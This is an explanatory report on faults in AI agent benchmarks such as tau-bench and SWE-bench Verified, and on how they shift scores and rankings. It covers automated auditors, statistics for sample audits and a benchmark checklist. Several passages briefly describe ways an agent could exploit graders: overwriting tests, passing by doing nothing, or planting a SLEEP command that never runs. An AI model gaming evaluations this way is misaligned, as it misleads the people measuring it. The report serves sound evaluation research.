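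The 42.2% rate for safety benchmarks is the least certain of the main results. The human review covered 12 benchmarks, none of them safety benchmarks. Three of the 22 safety benchmarks account for about 30% of the group's flagged tasks, and in two of those three the model flagged nearly every task it read. In each, one real fault may affect the whole benchmark, or the audit's criteria may not suit it. The rate for OS-Harm, which tests whether agents that operate a computer behave safely, was much lower, at 8 of 110 tasks.

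### Scores after removing the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks their audit had flagged. They used a version of the audit that also reads records of agents' runs, which finds more major faults. Removing every task with a major or minor flag raised the average score by about 10 points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. Removing only tasks with major flags raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about 5 points.

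Removing hard tasks would raise scores even if those tasks were sound, so a higher score doesn't prove that the removed tasks were broken. The model might also be more likely to flag a task because an agent failed it. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the model also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The same system stayed first on each leaderboard, but others moved many places. On SWE-bench Verified, one system rose from fifteenth to seventh and another fell from fifth to thirteenth. These moves look large because the scores were close, with only 0.8 points separating fourth place from fifteenth after filtering.

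Filtering tasks out of Terminal-Bench 2 moved the Droid agent with GPT-5.3-Codex from seventh to second, and ForgeCode with Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to twelfth. ForgeCode went from 1.1 points ahead of Droid to 3.6 points behind, so it had done better than Droid on the removed tasks. It may have guessed what faulty tests required, or some of those tasks may have been sound and ForgeCode was good at them.

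### Two other automated auditors

*BenchGuard* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler auditor, which asks a model in a single request to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading code and environment. The auditor found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers later confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped validate its 102 tasks. The faults in the table above are the same 12, and because BenchGuard found all of them, they can't show how many faults it misses.

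BixBench provides a better test, because experts had independently corrected 24 separate faults in 17 of the 50 tasks that Tu and colleagues audited. The best single model identified 13 of the faults exactly, and five models together identified 20. Running all five cost less than $15, but they produced 383 reports, including duplicates, for people to sort through. Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on the same tasks, using the model that had performed best in BenchGuard, and it found 15 of the 24.

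All five models also reported a problem that the experts had missed. One task is to find all genes with significantly different activity, but the reference solution silently drops two samples first. An agent that used all the data could get a different answer and fail.

*AgentSuite* describes a third auditor, COBA, which adds fixed rules to the model's review. It checks for conflicts among the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring, and reportedly agrees closely with expert reviewers. All three auditors compare the parts of a task with one another, so they could miss a misunderstanding that affects every part.

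### Two years of corrections to τ-bench

The history of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks shows how hard it is to repair even a small, carefully handwritten benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original set lists known faults in 24 of the tasks. Some recorded solutions have the wrong passenger details or make cancellations that the policy forbids. Other tasks have unclear descriptions or involve dates that have already passed.

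Princeton also publishes scores for the 26 remaining tasks, which range from 32.1% to 83.1%, compared with 21.3% to 58.8% on the full set. If both lists cover the same 13 agents, their average score rose from 44% to 62%, which implies that they passed about 25% of the faulty tasks. So the faulty tasks weren't all impossible, and some of the passes may have been undeserved. A drawback of the smaller set is that each task now accounts for almost four percentage points of an agent's score.

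An error in a recorded solution does the most damage when it involves a change to the database. *SABER* (2025), a study of agents' runs on τ-bench, finds that mistakes in calls that change data, such as refunds, largely determine whether an agent passes. On the airline tasks, each such call above or below the expected number reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92%, depending on the model. This is partly because τ-bench grades the final state of the database. Under that grading, one wrong refund in the recorded solution can reverse the verdict, while an unnecessary look-up usually makes no difference.

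In March 2026 Sierra released τ³-bench, the successor to Barres and Dong's τ²-Bench, with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an Amazon project called τ²-Bench Verified, and Anthropic contributed several others. Cao compared the files and found changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks.

Cao also found seven airline tasks in which the policy itself was ambiguous, so more than one response was reasonable. All seven were among the 29 that Sierra changed. Three models attempted every task four times:

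| Model | Seven ambiguous tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 40.0% |

Leaving out the ambiguous tasks raises GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and the others' by less than one, so GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

One unclear rule lets an agent offer a certificate as compensation for delays "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but doesn't specify whether a customer who keeps the reservation unchanged can also have one. In Task 27, the recorded solution issued a $150 certificate and left the reservation unchanged, and all 12 attempts failed. In one attempt, GPT-5 treated a flight change as a requirement, so it changed the flights and then issued the certificate. It made both of the recorded calls but failed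 because the flight change altered the database.

Sierra has since reversed the expected outcome, so the agent should now refuse the certificate. Cao takes the reversal as evidence that the rule is ambiguous. Sierra classified the original solution as incorrect, which is also reasonable because the rule mentions customers who want to change or cancel. Whether a task has an unclear policy or a wrong answer can be a matter of judgement.

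Ambiguity also doesn't explain every failure on these seven tasks, since some were ordinary mistakes. In all four attempts at another compensation task, Kimi went wrong before reaching the disputed question. In three attempts at a different task, Mistral correctly stated a restriction and then violated it. But Cao argues that difficulty can't be the whole explanation for the low scores, because the strongest model had the largest drop.

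A second unclear rule shows the limits of correcting one task at a time. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets customers upgrade to a better cabin. It leaves unclear whether a customer can upgrade first and then change flights. In τ²-Bench, the recorded solution to Task 32 used this workaround, while agents that tried it in Task 45 failed.

Sierra left the policy unchanged and rewrote the customers' instructions. The customer in Task 32 now asks for the upgrade, and the one in Task 45 refuses it. These versions are compatible if the policy allows the workaround, because an agent can't use it when the customer refuses to upgrade, though Cao describes them as opposite answers to the same question. The rule is still unclear, so anyone who writes a new task about it has to guess whether the workaround is allowed. A generator such as TASTE, which writes tasks for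 the same airline, could repeat the ambiguity in many new tasks.

Cao suggests settling each question for every task by adding a sentence to the policy. Builders can also have the tools enforce the rules. The retail policy also has two gaps, but neither affected any of the 114 retail tasks. Once an agent has modified an order, the tools reject any further changes, so a different reading of the policy can't lead to a different result.

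### Are generated benchmarks worse than hand-written ones?

None of these audits includes a controlled comparison. The closest evidence is the number of major flags that Auto Benchmark Audit gave to individual benchmarks, and that evidence is mixed.

| Benchmark | How its developers made the tasks | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench telecom | A program combined small components | 0 of 114 |
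| Toolathlon | People wrote or collected them | 44 of 108 (41%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineers reviewed tasks from repository history | 21 of 500 (4%) |
| SWE-bench-Live | A pipeline collected tasks from repository history | 70 of 200 (35%) |

Generation may look better in the first two rows only because its tasks were simpler. The telecom tasks use one company's tools and a limited set of components, so a program can work out the correct result. Toolathlon's tasks involve many applications and sometimes information from the web, so there are far more opportunities to make a mistake when writing them. People might also have made few errors writing the telecom tasks, and a pipeline that tried to produce Toolathlon's tasks might have made more.

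The two coding benchmarks are more alike, since both use real issues and fixes. Their results suggest that human review removes many faults. Consistent with this, PAIChecker found that mismatched tasks were more common in less carefully reviewed datasets. But the two benchmarks draw on different projects and periods. Because people wrote the original issues and most of the code in both, the comparison is between automated and human checking, and it provides little evidence about whether models or people write better tests.

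Hand-written tests also have many faults. About half of the original τ-bench airline tasks were faulty, as were more than half of the BIRD questions that Jin and colleagues examined. MCP-Atlas, whose tasks human experts wrote, gave the wrong verdict in 13.5% of the audited runs. People have also had more chances to find faults in popular benchmarks like these than in a new generated benchmark that few have used.

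Using a model as the auditor could also make generated tests look more accurate than they are, because the auditor may be more likely to share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the tests than with a human author.

A fair comparison of human-written and pipeline-generated tests would use the same tools, database, policy and grader for both. The two sets would also need similar kinds of requests and gold sequences of similar length, since a pipeline could otherwise look more accurate just because it wrote simpler tasks. Experts could then review the tests without knowing which ones the pipeline wrote.

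## How much do faulty tests change scores, and how much checking is enough?

A benchmark with some faulty tests can still put agents in the right order. It depends on how many faulty tests there are and whether some agents pass more of them than others. A simple formula shows the effect on an agent's score:

observed score = (1 − e)s + eb

Here e is the share of tests that are faulty, s is the agent's score on the sound tests, and b is its score on the faulty ones.

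Suppose 20% of the tests are faulty, and two agents solve 90% and 80% of the sound ones. If neither agent ever passes a faulty test, they score 72% and 64%. Both scores are too low, but the better agent still comes first. But if the first agent passes 10% of the faulty tests and the second passes 60%, they score 74% and 76%, so the weaker agent comes first.

### When faulty tests change the order

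Subtracting one agent's score from the other's gives the gap between them:

observed gap = (1 − e)(s₁ − s₂) + e(b₁ − b₂)

If both agents do equally well on the faulty tests, the second term is zero, so the gap shrinks slightly but the order stays the same. Random mistakes, such as typos in the expected answers, tend to have this effect because no agent is especially likely to match them. A fault that favours one style of answer does more harm. For example, a grader that accepts only one date format helps every agent that uses it. An answer key can also favour agents that share its author's misunderstandings, which is partly why the ranking changed so much when Jin and colleagues corrected the BIRD questions.

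*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of code efficiency, cites a study of image classifiers in which correcting the labels left the rankings on two full test sets unchanged. The rankings changed only when the researchers increased the share of originally mislabelled images. When that share rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. *BigO(Bench)* attributes such reversals to models that have learned the annotators' mistakes.

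Even a few faulty tests can change the rankings on a crowded leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with an incorrect patch, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

In this formula, b₁ and b₂ must lie between 0 and 1, so faulty tests can add at most e to an agent's lead. They could therefore fully explain a five-point lead if 20% of the tests were faulty, but not if only 3% were, although chance might still explain it.

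### Why faults matter more near the ceiling

As agents improve, they fail fewer sound tests, so faulty tests account for a larger share of their remaining failures. The table assumes that 5% of the tests are faulty and that the agent never passes them.

| Score on sound tests | Observed score | Share of failures caused by faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
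| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

An agent that already solves every sound test can raise its score only by passing faulty ones, which it might do by remembering the published answers. The true gaps between the best agents are also small, so a modest difference in how many faulty tests they pass can reverse their ranking.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) found this pattern in 15 older benchmarks of maths, reading and other skills. The researchers had several models answer each question, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions caused more than half of the failures.

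The other failures were the models' own mistakes. After the researchers repaired or removed the faulty questions, there were still no perfect scores on most of the benchmarks. The models dated from January 2025, and today's would probably do better, but the study shows why builders should read the last few failures before dismissing them as noise.

### How many tests to audit

To estimate e, a builder can have experts check a random sample of the tests. If a share p of the tests is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if experts find no faults in 100 tests, the builder can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. If they find five, the true rate could be from roughly 2% to 11%.

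A larger sample narrows the range slowly. Finding 20 faults in 400 tests gives the same estimate of 5%, with a range of about 3% to 8%. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts took about 11 minutes to review each run. If checking a test takes as long, 100 tests would take about 18 hours and 400 about 73. A builder with only 50 tests might as well check them all.

The amount of checking needed therefore depends on the size of the lead. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 tests is enough to rule out faulty tests as the whole explanation for a five-point lead. Finding five faults is not, because the true fault rate could be 11%. A 20-point lead is too large for faulty tests to explain fully in either case. These are worst-case limits and assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

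If the audit finds too many faults, the builder has to fix the pipeline and draw a new sample, because repairing only the faulty tests does little for the ones nobody checked. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a generated benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, did this in three rounds. In each round, reviewers checked 100 pairs of tasks and the developers fixed the pipeline. The reviewers found ambiguous requests, environments that hadn't loaded properly, and prompts that hinted at the right behaviour. After the developers froze the benchmark, three annotators checked another 100 pairs and judged 2%, 4% and 6% of them flawed. In a sample of 100, a rate of 6% is consistent with a true rate as high as about 12%.

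### Why auditing only failures gives no overall rate

Reading the tests that agents fail is an efficient way to find faults, but it can't show how common faults are overall. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) illustrates the difference with ImageNet's validation set, in which people had already relabelled all 50,000 images. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

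An audit of those images alone would have overstated the error rate more than fivefold. It would also have missed about four-fifths of the wrong labels, judging by these figures. On the mislabelled images outside that group, at least one classifier had given the same wrong answer as the label.

Estimates for SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this and an assumption about tasks that only one or two systems had solved, they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI later audited the tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently and found enough faults to put the rate at 16% or more. The reviewers may have applied different standards, but the earlier estimate also left out faults in tasks that most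 of the systems passed.

An audit that covers only the tests flagged by an automated filter is incomplete for the same reason. OpenAI's reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, for instance, left out the 445 tasks that its filter had passed. If experts had checked a random 100 of those and found five broken, that would imply about 22 broken tasks among the 445, and the overall rate would rise from 27–34% to 30–37%.

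Checking unflagged items can also reveal defects that a filter misses. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports a blind audit of 12 more tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to malicious instructions. The audit found a defect that nobody had flagged.

Checking equal numbers of passes and failures can give a misleading error rate. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) checked 90 passes and 90 failures decided by a model judge in *MultiVerse*, a benchmark of office and personal tasks across 35 simulated services. They found 11 mistakes, all among the failures. That is 6% of the sample, but they point out that it doesn't estimate the judge's overall error rate. If only a tenth of all decisions were failures, for example, the overall rate would be nearer 1%.

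### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the lessons from earlier benchmarks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts:

- The ten items on task validity cover the setup. For example, the environment should reset between runs, the agent shouldn't be able to see the answers, and someone should have verified that each task is solvable.
- The 20 items on outcome validity cover the grader. If a program compares final states, it should accept every valid result and notice unwanted changes elsewhere.
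- The 13 items on reporting include statistical uncertainty, the measured effect of known faults, and the scores of people and of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

Running an agent that does nothing costs almost nothing and can expose a serious fault, as it did in τ-bench.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives some of the estimated effects on scores.

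| Benchmark | Fault | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance coding) | An agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | An agent can pass by doing nothing | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

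The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are the scores an agent could get by exploiting the fault, so an agent that makes an honest attempt may gain much less. The other two figures come from re-examining the work of actual AI systems, so they are better estimates of how far published scores were off.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for the command `SLEEP` in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This inflated performance by 32.5 points.

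A good score on the checklist doesn't guarantee sound tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity on its website, but audits have since found many faults in both. Both benchmarks earned credit because people had verified the reference solutions, but a builder still needs a random audit to find out how many mistakes those people missed.

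Several newer projects have adopted the checklist. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, reports that it meets every relevant item. An agent that does nothing scores zero on it because it produces no files. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to a test of whether agents can improve scientific models, and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

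Yang and colleagues used the checklist to compare MultiVerse with five similar benchmarks. MultiVerse met 28 of the 33 items that applied to it, while the others ranged from 14 of 31 to 26 of 33. Only MultiVerse reported a trivial agent's score, 0 out of 397 tasks. Yang and colleagues were assessing their own benchmark, though, and an outside assessment would be more convincing. They do disclose failures, including some checks that reject correct answers because of how the answers are worded.

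### What a builder should publish

A builder should name the source dataset and its exact version so that users can tell whether the converted benchmark includes later corrections to the source. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that label errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in datasets derived from ImageNet as in ImageNet itself.

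Users also need to know which models wrote, filtered and graded the tests, and which one simulated the customer. For example, Ma and colleagues disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 had checked the tasks in MM-ToolSandBox, so users can give less weight to its narrow lead on that benchmark.

Counting the tests that survive each stage can reveal a loss of coverage. One of Liang and colleagues' filters removed 95% of ComplexFuncBench, a loss that is visible in their counts but that an average score would have hidden. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which tests the values that agents act on, publishes a log of how its developers handled each of 4,335 sets of scoring rules.

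An audited error rate should come with its sample size, sampling method and range of uncertainty. Automated checks can't replace a human audit, since people had to correct about one in six tasks that had gone through *τ-Emotion-Bench*'s replay. For *Agent-ValueBench*, experts rated 120 sampled tasks, and 95.6% averaged at least four points out of five, with an uncertainty range of 91.6% to 98.2%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends reporting how often the grader rejects correct work.

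The effect on scores can be smaller than the error rate. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model judges' verdicts with human ones, 8 of 200 results changed. Six successes became failures and two failures became successes, so the success rate fell only from 44% to 42%.

Publishing results with and without disputed tests shows whether a conclusion depends on them. Kamiński and colleagues' ranking stayed the same without their inconsistent tasks, but GPT-5's lead over Kimi grew without Cao's ambiguous tasks. The builder should choose the disputed tests without looking at which agents passed them, or the choice could favour one agent.

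Finally, every correction needs a version number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, evaluates models on the 484 of 500 tasks that work on its systems (*SWE-bench Verified*). An agent that solves 400 of the full 500 would score 80%, but its score on the smaller set could be anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6%, depending on which tasks are missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends versioning the tasks, environment and grader together. This matters because the OSWorld tasks broke when the websites changed, even though their instructions stayed the same.

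### When imperfect tests are good enough

A developer looking for an agent's weaknesses can use much rougher tests than a developer ranking agents, provided that someone reads the failures. A faulty test then wastes a few minutes of that person's time, whereas in a ranking it changes the result.

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 tests, of which 10% are faulty. An agent solves 95% of the sound tests and none of the faulty ones, so it fails 145 tests, and 45 of those failures are real. At 11 minutes each, reading all 145 takes about 27 hours, or roughly 35 minutes for each real failure. That could be a good use of time if the agent is about to handle refunds. The developer can fix the agent and keep the tests confirmed as sound to check that the same problems don't return.

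The same 1,000 tests could easily give the wrong ranking. The agent scores 85.5%, but a rival that solves only 93% of the sound tests and passes 20% of the faulty ones scores 85.7%.

Failures are most useful when they reveal a pattern. When Vendrow and colleagues examined the real errors that remained after their clean-up, they noticed that several models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first more than 85% of the time. A developer can investigate a weakness like that without knowing the benchmark's exact error rate.

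For finding an agent's failures, variety in the tests often matters more than precision. A thousand rough tests that cover many combinations of tools may reveal more failures than 50 polished ones that repeat the same few combinations. But passing every test doesn't show that an agent is safe to use, because the pipeline may never have generated a situation in which the agent fails.

Reading the failures also won't reveal bad work that the grader passed, so the developer needs to read a random sample of the passes and run an agent that does nothing.
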